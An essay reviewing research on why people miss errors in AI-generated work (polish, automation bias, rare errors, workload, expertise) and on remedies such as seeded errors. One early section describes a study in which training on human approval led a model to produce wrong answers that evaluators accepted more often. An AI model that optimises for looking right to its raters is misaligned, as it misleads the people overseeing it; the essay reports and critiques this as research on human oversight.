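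Readers vary in how far they have adjusted. On Freelancer, employers changed their behaviour within a month, and experienced employers changed most. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) found that people still form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, despite the wide use of AI. Employers find out whether a job gets done, but someone reading a stranger's message rarely gets that kind of feedback. Some readers now hold polish against a text. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), participants who judged posts by whether they sounded like AI tended to rate the AI-altered ones as less trustworthy, though the correlation was weak (−0.18).

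### What training on approval rewards

The way developers train language models is another reason to distrust polish. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developers adjust the first model until its answers score well with the second. Raters can reward only what looks right to them, so training can produce more wrong answers that look right.

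Raters seem to like formatting. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed 137,113 votes on a French website where visitors compare answers from two AI models. An answer with one standard deviation more bold type had 19% higher odds of winning, after controlling for which model wrote it. But bold type may accompany better organised content, and correcting for formatting left the ranking of the models almost unchanged, so formatting explains only a small part of what voters prefer.

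Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the stronger claim that training a model on human approval makes its wrong answers harder to spot. In one task, a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Human evaluators had three minutes with the story to decide which answer was correct. After the model was trained on approval, evaluators approved its answers more often, although the answers were hardly more accurate. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the experiment and from 47% to 70% in another. In a programming task, where evaluators had ten minutes and could run the code, acceptance of wrong programs rose by 18 percentage points. Some of the faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

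Other researchers later found serious problems with this experiment. According to the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, the software cut the stories so short during training that 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the model that scored the answers did not see the story. When the critics supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation. They also accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead.

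The 2024 figures are therefore a poor guide to the effects of ordinary training. The experiment is better evidence about the special case where the model cannot work out the right answer, the scorer cannot recognise it, and training can reward only a convincing argument. This may still happen when people rate long reports or research plans that they have no time to check.

### Ease of reading and the halo effect

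Polish may influence reviewers even when it is uninformative, for two well-known psychological reasons. The first is *processing fluency*, which is how easy information feels to take in. People tend to judge information that feels easy to take in as more likely to be true. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) calls the result a "Fluency Trap", in which readers go on trusting fluent text as if it still took effort to write. The second is the *halo effect*, in which a good impression of one quality tends to improve judgements of others, as when a well-dressed applicant seems more competent.

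*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) reports something like a halo effect in people's evaluations of answers from several AI models. The evaluators had separate criteria, such as correctness, relevance and whether the claims rested on evidence, but often merged them into a single impression that depended on form and fluency. They relied more on these surface qualities as the tasks became denser.

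There is also a simpler possibility, which is that a reviewer takes polish to mean the work is finished and that the author does not want a rethink. The three explanations make different predictions about a draft that looks professional but is slow to read:

| Explanation | Effect of the draft on scrutiny | Effect of telling reviewers that it is an early draft |
|---|---|---|
| Processing fluency | No drop, since the text is hard to read | None |
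| Halo effect | A drop | Little, as long as the good impression remains |
| Belief that the work is finished | A drop | Scrutiny recovers |

Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, tested ease of reading against accuracy. Their 306 participants saw an original text beside a translation. Some got a version that a language model had written to be easy to read, and others got one that the researchers had revised to keep more of the original's content. For simple stories, participants rated the more faithful version higher. For difficult literary and philosophical prose, there was no reliable difference. Participants did not favour the easier version for either kind of text, which suggests that ease of reading did not dominate their judgement. With the difficult texts, it is more likely that they could not tell what the translation had lost, even with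 the original in front of them.

Fluency may affect writers more than reviewers. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), people who revised AI-written abstracts were more confident in their edits than people who revised human-written ones, mostly because they found the AI text more readable. Reviewers who did not know where the abstracts came from accepted both kinds about equally often.

Spinellis argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026) that code reviewers, too, can approve a tidy change because it feels easy to follow. A programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, or the change will probably fail, but a reviewer can approve a change without understanding it. The argument draws on general psychology, and Spinellis does not test it on reviewers.

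### Whether polish hides faults

Researchers can test whether polish hides faults by planting *seeded errors* in a document and counting who finds them. Atlassian, a company that makes software for teams, did this with 903 office workers, who were asked to review a colleague's proposal for reducing the number of requests to an IT helpdesk. The proposal was to build a self-help website, but it had no plan for getting employees to use the site, and it measured success by visits to the site instead of by the number of helpdesk requests. A reviewer who only corrected the grammar would not find either flaw.

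Each participant saw one of three versions: a rough draft, a draft that AI had polished, or the polished draft with the label "Status: Early Draft" and an explicit request for feedback. Reviewers of the unlabelled polished draft were 22% less likely than reviewers of the rough draft to flag the missing plan and 15% less likely to flag the wrong measure. They were also 18% less willing to give feedback, 1.7 times as likely to think the author had put in a lot of effort, and 2.5 times as likely to think the draft was close to final. Atlassian gives the drops in relative terms, so readers cannot tell from them whether most reviewers found the flaws or only a few did.

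Reviewers spent 62% longer on the polished draft and read it 31% more slowly, yet they found less. This counts against the explanation that reviewers skim polished work. It also rules out the simplest version of the fluency account, because this draft was not easy to read.

Atlassian's polishing corrected the grammar and added formatting, but it also replaced plain words with business language and probably made the draft longer. If "31% slower" means 31% fewer words a minute, the polished text was about 12% longer (1.62 × 0.69 ≈ 1.12). If it means 31% more time per word, the text was about 24% longer (1.62 ÷ 1.31 ≈ 1.24). Both estimates would be too high if some of the extra time went on writing comments. Wordier text could hide a flaw even from a reviewer who was not impressed by it. The experiment is good evidence that an AI rewrite can make flaws harder to find, but it cannot separate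 the effect of polish from the effects of vocabulary and length. A version with only the spelling and layout corrected would help separate them.

The labelled version kept the polish, so it gives some evidence about how reviewers' beliefs affected their criticism. The share who thought the draft was nearly final fell from 37% to 21%, and willingness to criticise returned to the level for the rough draft. The share who credited the author with a lot of effort rose from 64% to 69%. If a good impression of the author had been holding criticism back, the label should not have helped. The belief that the work was finished is a better explanation, although the request for feedback may have had as much effect as the label. Atlassian says the label and the request together almost entirely remove the effect of the polish. Its detailed figures for the label cover finality, effort and willingness to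 criticise, so there is less evidence that reviewers also found the flaws again.

The label is an easy remedy with little downside for the author. By contrast, Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* found that readers thought less of a colleague who disclosed using AI, even when the work was identical.

Managers and people aged 46 or over found the flaws about as often with polish as without it, while entry-level staff and people under 30 found far fewer in the polished version. Atlassian takes this as a sign that experience protects reviewers. That may be true, but only about 300 people saw each version, and far fewer of them were managers, so the study could have missed a moderate drop among managers. Managers also tend to be older, and the comparison does not show whether age, seniority or knowledge of similar projects made the difference.

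Records of everyday use are consistent with the experiment but harder to interpret. For its *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026), which makes the AI model Claude, analysed 9,830 conversations from one week in January. Claude produced an artifact in 1,209 of them. Users in these conversations were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

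Anthropic suggests that users may treat work that looks finished as finished. It also notes that they may check the work elsewhere, by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague, and that facts matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing a web page. The comparison is also limited as evidence about polish because Claude's ordinary answers are polished too, so the two groups of conversations differ more clearly in what people wanted than in how polished the results were. The index therefore shows that people question artifacts less within the conversation, but not whether they examine them less overall.

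### Lower ratings, same approvals

Experienced reviewers doing their usual job might resist polish better than office workers in an online experiment. Police supervisors are a useful test because they approve reports as part of their work. Axon sells Draft One, which drafts police reports from body-camera recordings. Axon's *Draft One: quality study overview* says that 24 experts rated Draft One's reports better than officers' own in terminology and coherence, and similar in completeness and objectivity.

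In an independent test, Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, and colleagues had 92 supervisors rate 80 reports without knowing which ones involved AI. The supervisors had an average of 21.8 years' experience of approving reports, and gave 354 ratings. According to the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, 20 of the reports came from Draft One. The AI reports used more complex language and were less readable. Supervisors could not tell them apart from the others, and rated them about the same overall but lower on accuracy. Adams describes the difference in accuracy as a drop from roughly the 50th to the 36th percentile.

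The more elaborate reports received lower accuracy ratings, the opposite of what a simple halo effect would predict. Processing fluency predicts lower ratings because the AI reports were harder to read, but the supervisors' ratings did not vary with the measures of complexity from report to report. The supervisors may have noticed problems with the content. But they were rating how accurate the reports seemed, so the lower ratings may not mean the reports were less accurate.

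The statistical evidence for the fall is modest. The accuracy result has a p-value of 0.038, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time, and accuracy was one of six qualities the supervisors rated. The AI reports scored lower on all six, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time if the ratings were independent. The ratings probably weren't independent, because a supervisor who dislikes one aspect of a report tends to mark down the rest.

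Despite the lower accuracy ratings, supervisors approved about 22% of the reports in each group. Adams and colleagues see this as a failure of oversight. The tool works only from a transcript, so it leaves out anything that nobody said aloud, and supervisors rated its reports as less complete without approving fewer of them. The ACLU takes the more optimistic view that experienced police managers are not fooled by AI prose. Both readings fit the data, because a supervisor can notice that a report is weaker and still consider it good enough to sign. The matching approval rates also don't prove that AI made no difference. If the ratings were spread evenly over the reports, only about 90 were for AI reports, and a true gap in approval rates of up to roughly ten percentage points in either direction could have produced the same result.

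## Other reasons reviewers miss errors: trust in machines, habit and workload

Reviewers can miss a fault in a polished draft for reasons unrelated to its polish. They may believe the machine that wrote it is competent. They may have read fifty sound drafts in a row and stopped expecting a faulty one. Or they may have too many drafts to read any of them properly. It is easy to blame polish for all these missed faults, because AI drafts tend to be polished, mostly sound and numerous at the same time.

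An experimenter can separate the causes by changing one and holding the others constant:

| Possible cause | What to change | What should happen if the cause is real |
|---|---|---|
| Surface polish | The wording and layout | Reviewers find fewer faults in the tidier version |
| Trust in the machine | Who or what reviewers think made the work | They find fewer faults when they think it was AI |
| Fading vigilance | The share of items that are faulty | They miss the same fault more often when few other items have one |
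| Workload | The number of items, or the time allowed | They miss more faults under pressure, in rough and polished work alike |

Atlassian's experiment varied how polished a proposal was. Each reviewer read only one proposal, supposedly written by a colleague, so trust in machines, habit formed over a long run of sound drafts, and heavy workload can't explain why reviewers found fewer problems in the polished version. Those three causes need separate experiments.

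### Trust: what an AI label changes

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to miss its errors, because a machine produced it. For example, a doctor might follow a wrong recommendation from diagnostic software, or overlook a tumour that the software failed to flag. If the doctor would have followed the same recommendation from a colleague, the problem is deference in general, not automation bias. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

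Label experiments can detect both. Everyone sees the same work, but the researchers tell some people that it came from AI and others that it came from a person. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a checklist stating which answers were right, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The mark was too low in the harsh version, where the student had four right answers and deserved 8, and too high in the lenient version, where the student had one and deserved 2. The teachers read that either a colleague or an algorithm had proposed the mark, and then gave their own.

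When the proposed mark was harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.39 points from the fair mark on average, compared with 1.59 points for those who thought it came from an algorithm. After the researchers adjusted for the teachers' subjects, regions and backgrounds, this difference grew from 0.20 to 0.30 points, which gave their main result that teachers ended up 22% further from the fair mark under the AI label. The unadjusted difference of 14% also deserves some weight, because random assignment should already have made the groups similar. When the mark was lenient, the label made no reliable difference.

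The AI label therefore made teachers worse at correcting one kind of error, but it added only a little to a larger problem, which is that people tend to stay close to a number already on the page. Even when a colleague had supposedly proposed the harsh mark, the average teacher's mark was almost half as far off as the proposed one, although the checklist showed which answers were right.

"Trust" may also be the wrong word for what happened, because the teachers rated the algorithm as less fair, less competent and less accountable than a colleague. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. The researchers think that harshness made the algorithm look rigorous, and they attribute 73% of the effect to its perceived ability. This explanation is less well established than the effect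 itself. The teachers answered the questions about ability after giving their marks, so they may have been justifying what they had just done. On average, they also rated the algorithm's ability below a colleague's even when it was harsh.

Two experiments on code found no such deference. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code, three of which contained seeded errors. The description of each piece stated whether its author had used AI, and a job title identified the author as a junior or a principal engineer. Disclosing the use of AI had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, but the job title affected both. Engineers rated the same code lower for quality, readability and security when they thought a junior colleague had written it. Reviewers may therefore judge an agent's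 code more favourably when a senior engineer submits it.

Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed code. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Participants looked at passages for longer when they had the label. For one of the more complex passages, the increase was about 15 seconds, or 60%. Many participants said they had reviewed the AI code more thoroughly, but their eyes moved across it in jumps of about the same length, and closer reading usually involves shorter jumps. They may have spent some of the extra time comparing the code with the request given to the tool, which appeared in the label and which 14 participants used in their reviews.

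Neither study reported how many of the planted faults the reviewers found. Butler and colleagues counted comments, and Khojah and colleagues deliberately did not assess performance. An engineer could rate code the same under both labels and still catch fewer faults under one, so these results contradict the finding about teachers less directly than they seem to.

The AI's role also differed between the two settings. In the grading experiment, the algorithm proposed a verdict, which a teacher could accept by leaving it unchanged. In the code experiments, AI had supposedly helped write the code, and the reviewers had to reach their own verdict. An AI-drafted reply to a patient falls between the two, because it is both work to judge and a ready-made answer.

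Familiarity with AI probably matters as well. Almost 98% of the Microsoft engineers used AI to write code. Butler and colleagues cite a study at a Chinese technology company in which reviewers who had not adopted AI rated AI-assisted engineers as less competent, while reviewers who had adopted it did not. They also cite an older experiment in which programmers rejected patches more often when the patches were labeled as machine-written. Some of the Microsoft engineers may not have noticed the AI disclosure, which was one sentence in the description. Their written feedback on code with the disclosure mentioned AI in only 28 of 238 cases.

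Experts can also give AI too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists underweighted AI predictions, and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people also responded too little to AI predictions, yet they made less effort when the AI was confident.

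### Habit: when errors become rare

People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect* and have studied it mostly in visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. Unlike automation bias, it doesn't depend on who or what produced the items, so a reviewer of a very reliable colleague's work should be prone to it too.

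Part of the effect is rational. An ideal reviewer who wanted to minimise the total cost of mistakes would reject an item when

P(evidence | faulty) / P(evidence | sound) > [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

where p is the share of items that are faulty. The left side measures how strongly the things the reviewer has noticed point to a fault. If a false alarm costs as much as a miss, the threshold is 24 when 4% of items are faulty and 49 when 2% are. Even an ideal reviewer would therefore let more doubtful items through as errors became rarer. Real reviewers may also stop looking as carefully, and so notice less in the first place.

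Fading vigilance can cancel out the benefit of a better AI system. Suppose that a system makes 40 errors in every 1,000 items and reviewers catch 75% of them. Its successor makes only 20 errors, but the reviewers have come to expect sound work and catch only 40%. More errors now escape:

- before: 40 × (1 − 0.75) = 10
- after: 20 × (1 − 0.40) = 12

These figures are invented, but in general more errors escape if the share that reviewers miss grows by a larger factor than the number of errors falls. In the example, the number of errors halved while the share missed rose from 25% to 60%, a factor of 2.4. If reviewers had been catching fewer than half of the errors, halving the errors would reduce the number that escape even if the reviewers stopped looking altogether.

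Researchers don't yet know whether vigilance falls this steeply when people review AI work. Yu and colleagues found that approvals rose among repeat reviewers, which could reflect falling vigilance or better code.

In a 2025 study in npj Digital Medicine, Biro and colleagues planted errors in four of 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and counted how many of the errors 20 primary care physicians caught when reviewing the drafts. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the experiment. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors: a typo in a medication's name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that mistook a child's diabetic emergency for a stomach bug.

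At least 13 of the 20 physicians (65%) missed each error, and the average physician missed two thirds of them. Only one dealt with all four. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least 20% must have edited it and left the error in. An edit is therefore poor evidence that a reviewer has checked the substance. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they found the drafts trustworthy.

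Biro and colleagues suggest that vigilance may have declined because most of the drafts were sound. That is plausible, but their experiment cannot isolate the cause. It had no human-written drafts for comparison, so the physicians might have missed just as many errors in a colleague's replies. It also used only one error rate, and four faulty drafts in 18 is not especially rare. A better test of habit would give a second group of physicians the same four faulty drafts among many more sound ones. Even if habit does reduce vigilance, physicians who catch only a third of errors would send fewer faulty replies if the AI made half as many errors, even if they then caught none.

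### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found that many people are not careful even with an AI system that is often wrong, so rare errors are not the whole problem. They call adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny *cognitive surrender*. In *cognitive offloading*, by contrast, a person hands over a specific task but stays in charge of the reasoning. Nave's example of offloading in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) is using a calculator. Shaw and Nave also see surrender as a broader habit of letting the AI do the thinking, whereas they see automation bias as a matter of specific errors.

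Their three experiments used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. In the first experiment, some of the 359 participants could consult a chatbot. They didn't know that the researchers had set it to give confident wrong answers to about half the puzzles and right answers to the rest.

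| | Share of puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, with the right answer | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, with a wrong answer | 31.5% |

Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Access to it raised their average confidence from 65% to 77%.

Across both kinds of puzzle, people with access to the chatbot solved about 51%, slightly more than people without it. But they could barely tell its good answers from its bad ones, which is what a reviewer needs to do.

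In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. These participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong advice, compared with 20% for the others. Wrong advice still lowered their scores considerably. They solved 45.5% of the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% of those they did without it. The same participants received both payment and feedback, so the experiment can't show which helped.

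Reviewers sometimes need to admit that they can't judge a piece of work and pass it to someone who can. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied a similar willingness to admit not knowing in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because language models usually get these wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In one experiment, they declined 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time when they could ask AI for advice. In another, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

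The researchers then offered 10 cents for each right answer and charged 10 cents for each wrong one, with a reminder before every question. People with access to AI declined to answer 8% of the time, up from 2%, but people without it declined 41% of the time. It also made little difference whether people had asked for the advice. When it appeared automatically and no money was at stake, they declined only 1% of the time.

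Neither set of experiments tested whether participants would also accept the same wrong answers from a person or a website, so they show that people defer to an available answer, but not that they do so because it came from a machine. The participants were also answering questions rather than checking someone else's work, and a reviewer with a duty to look for faults might be more careful. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' study were reviewing drafts and still missed most of the errors, so a duty to check is not enough by itself.

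### Workload: too much to read

Reviewers check each item less closely when there are more of them, because their time and attention are limited. Suppose every three minutes a developer spends reviewing a code change halves the chance of missing a fault in it. With an hour to review ten changes, the developer can spend six minutes on each and will miss a quarter of the faults. With forty changes, the developer can spend only a minute and a half on each and will miss about 71%. If one change in ten is faulty, the expected number of missed faults rises from 0.25 to 2.8, which is about eleven times as many for four times as much code of the same quality and polish.

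Some of this reading is unnecessary. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined how 75 healthcare professionals in New York City used AI-drafted replies. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that got no response, and the professionals used only 19.4% of the drafts. The unused drafts added to the work of reviewing. The Dartmouth researchers say a draft can take longer to edit than to replace. A physician can then write the reply from scratch or check the draft less carefully, which is tempting on a busy day.

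Shaw and Nave's second experiment tested the effect of time pressure by giving some participants 30 seconds per puzzle and others unlimited time. On puzzles without the chatbot, the time limit cut the share of correct answers from 46.9% to 32.6%. The drop was similar when the chatbot was available. Some of these drops occurred because the researchers counted unfinished answers as wrong. Hurried participants followed the chatbot's wrong advice about as often as the others, 72% of the time compared with 75%.

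This suggests a check an organisation could run on its own reviews. If reviewers miss more faults in everyone's work when the queue is long, workload is a likely cause. If they miss more only in AI work, even when the queue and the faults are similar, trust or polish is a more likely cause.

### Remedies and their evidence

A remedy for one cause of missed errors may do nothing for another. For example, labelling a polished document as an early draft may make reviewers more willing to criticise it, but it does not reduce the amount of work awaiting review. An AI reviewer might reduce it, but people then have to decide how far to rely on that reviewer.

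The traditional remedy for overload is to keep each change small. A 2006 study of code reviews at Cisco by SmartBear, which sells review software, found that reviewers reported fewer defects per line when a change was longer than a few hundred lines. This is only moderate evidence, since long changes may contain more routine code and so fewer defects per line. Splitting a thousand lines into five changes also still leaves a thousand lines to read, and it can hide a fault in how two changes work together. A reviewer who sees the shop's invoice function in one change and its checkout page in another may never compare the units they use.

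In *risk-tiered review*, reviewers give the most scrutiny to the work that could do the most harm. They read a change to a payment system carefully but only glance at a corrected spelling. Suppose ten of the forty changes in the workload example are risky. If the developer spends five minutes on each of those and 20 seconds on each of the others, the total is still an hour, but the share of faults missed in the risky changes falls from 71% to about 31%. If the risky changes are also more likely to be faulty, the reviewer will find faults more often during the careful readings, which should help them stay alert.

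Sorting the work correctly is difficult. The faulty discount was in five tidy lines that might easily have been classed as low-risk. An organisation could sort items by the AI system's own confidence, but Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment suggests that reviewers who see high confidence will make less effort, so it may be better not to show them that score.

Planting known errors is a more direct remedy for fading vigilance. Airport security software adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real luggage and afterwards shows screeners whether they caught them. A company could do the same with AI drafts. In the earlier example, the better AI system made 20 errors in 1,000 items. Adding 30 items with planted errors would raise the faulty share from 2% to nearly 5%. If this raised detection from 40% back to 75%, reviewers would miss five real errors instead of 12.

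Seeding also measures how well reviewers are doing. If they catch 75% of the planted errors and find 15 real ones, the estimated number of real errors is 15 / 0.75 = 20, so they have missed about five. This estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones, and a convincing omission is harder to plant than a misspelled drug name. The system also has to remove every planted error that reviewers miss, or the test will add errors to the finished work. Shaw and Nave's third experiment offers some support for the feedback part of this remedy, though its participants were also being paid and faced errors about half the time.

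Reviewers can also form their own judgement before they see the AI's. This is a promising remedy for deference, because much of the harm in these experiments came from seeing an answer first. The teachers stayed close to the proposed mark, and people answering film questions stopped saying "I don't know" when the AI's answer appeared. A physician could read the patient's message and list what the reply needs before opening the draft. For the woman with nausea, that list might include asking whether she could be pregnant. The list should be short, since writing a full reply would use up the time the draft was supposed to save.

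The evidence for this remedy is still indirect. The experiments show that seeing an answer first can do harm, but not how much reviewers gain by seeing it second. The radiologists also treated their own information and the AI's prediction as independent, which is a reason for caution. If a doctor's reading and an AI's prediction are both based on the same shadow on a scan, their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate signs would be. A reviewer's list will also leave out anything the reviewer doesn't know to include.

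## What a reviewer must know to judge the work

A physician who has never learned that pregnancy often causes nausea will not notice that a draft leaves it out, however carefully they read. They lack *evaluative expertise*, the ability to tell sound work in a field from unsound work and to notice what is missing.

Higher education researchers have studied a closely related ability, which they call evaluative judgement. *Developing evaluative judgement* (Tai, Ajjawi and colleagues, 2018) defines it as the capability to decide how good one's own or someone else's work is, and separates understanding what good work looks like from applying that understanding to a particular piece. A reviewer who has the understanding may still fail to apply it when tired and facing a queue of forty changes, while one who never had it can't apply it even when rested.

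### Making, reasoning and using AI tools

Evaluative expertise overlaps with *productive skill*, the ability to make such work oneself, but people can have one without much of the other. An editor may improve novels for thirty years without being able to write one, and a gifted novelist may be unable to say why a colleague's plot fails. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, describe a similar distinction from the sociology of science. People with *contributory expertise* can do a field's work, while those with *interactional expertise* can't but have spent enough time among those who do to discuss the field as an insider would.

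Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, distinguish expertise, which comes from experience and training, from general intelligence, which is a matter of pure reasoning. Even a brilliant mathematician could miss the fault in the five-line invoice function that overcharged the online shop's customer, because finding it requires knowing that the shop stores a 15 percent discount as 0.15, which reasoning alone would not reveal.

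Someone can be skilled with AI tools without being able to judge the result. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave 20 professionals at a large technology company half an hour with a coding agent to build a model predicting which employees would leave their jobs. The data did not record who had left, so participants had to construct a stand-in for that outcome. Without guidance, the agent tended to build the stand-in from the same variables it then used for prediction. For example, it might label people with long hours and few meetings as leavers, then find that those two traits predict leaving. Data scientists call this *label leakage*. It produces accuracy above 90%, but that figure doesn't show whether the model can predict who will leave.

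Of the 15 participants who ended up with a trained model, 11 had models with this flaw, and none of the 11 noticed it. One had set several agents to criticise one another's work, and another had asked the agent whether the result met every requirement. Both handed in complete, polished analyses. Their checks were sensible, but neither knew enough to ask where the labels came from.

### The parts of evaluative expertise

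Two earlier examples, the invoice function and the proposal in Atlassian's experiment, can show what the ability consists of. The proposal was for a self-help website to reduce requests to an IT helpdesk. It had no plan for getting employees to use the site and measured success by visits.

A reviewer must first *reconstruct the intent*. The proposed website is meant to reduce helpdesk requests, so it has failed if thousands of people visit it and then call the helpdesk anyway. The function is meant to make the checkout page charge the right amount, which is a broader requirement than its one-line description covers. A reviewer who infers the purpose from the proposal or the code alone will judge the proposal as a plan for a website and the function as a piece of arithmetic, and will approve both.

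A reviewer who knows the purpose can work out *what a sound answer should contain* before reading. Someone who has launched an internal service would expect the proposal to cover who will use the site, how they will hear about it, what it will cost and how to tell whether it worked. A programmer would expect the function to use an agreed unit for discounts, follow a rounding rule and handle discounts above 100 percent.

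*Noticing absences* means remembering that expectation while reading a text that draws attention to other things. The proposal's pages about the website's features make it easy to forget the employees, and the function's passing test makes it easy to forget that nobody tested it with a discount in the form the shop stores it.

Reviewers can't check everything, so they also need to *know where such work usually fails*. Internal websites tend to fail because few people use them, and billing code tends to fail on units, rounding and unusual orders. This knowledge can also make a reviewer suspicious of a good result. In Ma and colleagues' study, some participants' models reported accuracy above 90%. Someone who knows how hard it is to predict when people will quit would have reason to suspect those models.

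A reviewer who suspects a fault then has to know which check would settle the matter, and rereading seldom does. The helpdesk's log would show whether most requests concern things a website could answer. Running the function on one real customer's order would expose the wrong total in a minute. Ma and colleagues found that people are much better at reading than at this kind of checking. They asked the same professionals to review a flawed plan and a flawed analysis without AI. More than half of the participants raised most of the faults that were stated in the text, and 70% objected to a decision to leave out employees who had not adopted the tool under study. Almost nobody found the faults that required comparing a claim with its evidence. For example, the analysis included a paragraph on what a negative correlation would mean, although the correlations reported beside it were about −0.005,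 which is practically zero, and all 20 participants missed the problem.

Finally, reviewers must *know the limits of their competence*. A manager can judge the proposal's plan and still need a security specialist to look at how employees will log in. A programmer who has never worked with sales tax should say so before approving the invoice code. Spinellis warns that people are bad at this, citing the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Students believed they understood devices such as can openers and sewing machines far better than they could explain them. Reviewers could test themselves by explaining how a change works without looking at it.

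But recognising a limit helps only if the reviewer has someone to ask. One designer in Ma and colleagues' study said she could not "really pick out issues" but would "keep reading". She honestly rated her own understanding at 1 out of 5 but still handed in the work.

### Whether old cues work on new errors

Experienced reviewers often sense a fault before they can say what it is. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, who studied how intuition goes wrong, and Gary Klein, who studied experts whose intuition works well, agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must contain regular cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick and clear feedback. Intensive care nurses can learn to recognise when a baby is developing an infection, but stock pickers have few regular cues to learn from, even with plenty of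 practice. People can feel sure of an intuition they had no way to learn, so their confidence doesn't show whether it is reliable.

Reviewers trained on human work have learned some cues about authors and others about the subject. Sloppy spelling suggests careless thought, a hesitant sentence shows where the writer was unsure, and someone who gets the hard part of a problem right seldom gets the easy part wrong. These cues about authors reflect how people work, so there is little reason to expect them to hold for AI. Cues about the subject still apply. Mixed-up units, for example, cause trouble in billing code whether a person or an AI wrote it.

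*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished physics research calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert a day or less. Two of the weaker agents tried to solve a four-dimensional problem with formulas from a paper that worked in five dimensions. Someone who has supervised students adapting a published method would look for that mistake.

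Claude Opus 5.5, one of the two best agents, was inconsistent. With web access, it got one problem wrong by taking the starting data from a related paper instead of using the data specified in the problem. Without web access, it solved that problem but failed another that it had solved with access. An examiner who has watched a student do one advanced calculation correctly can usually guess how the student will do on the next, but a reviewer can predict less from these results. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once under each condition, though, so some of the inconsistency may be chance.

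Spinellis argues, more pessimistically, that AI-generated code is harder to fault than human code. Human programmers err through slips, overload and misunderstanding, and a reviewer can often catch their mistakes by thinking about the problem differently. A language model produces what is most likely to come next, so even its mistakes look plausible. Spinellis infers this from how the models work and doesn't measure reviewers. The argument probably applies best to cues about the author, since a wrong number of dimensions is an error however natural the formula looks.

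Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest that reviewers will find it difficult to learn the habits of AI systems as they once learned those of colleagues. Companies replace their models every few months, so the telltale signs reviewers learned last year may be gone. Feedback is also often slow or absent. A developer learns at once from a crash that a review failed, but a manager who approves a memo with a flawed argument may never find out. Planted errors can supply some of the missing feedback, at least for the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. Until reviewers have learned better cues, unease about an AI draft is worth following up, but a lack of unease is a poor reason to approve it.

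### Critics who cannot do the work

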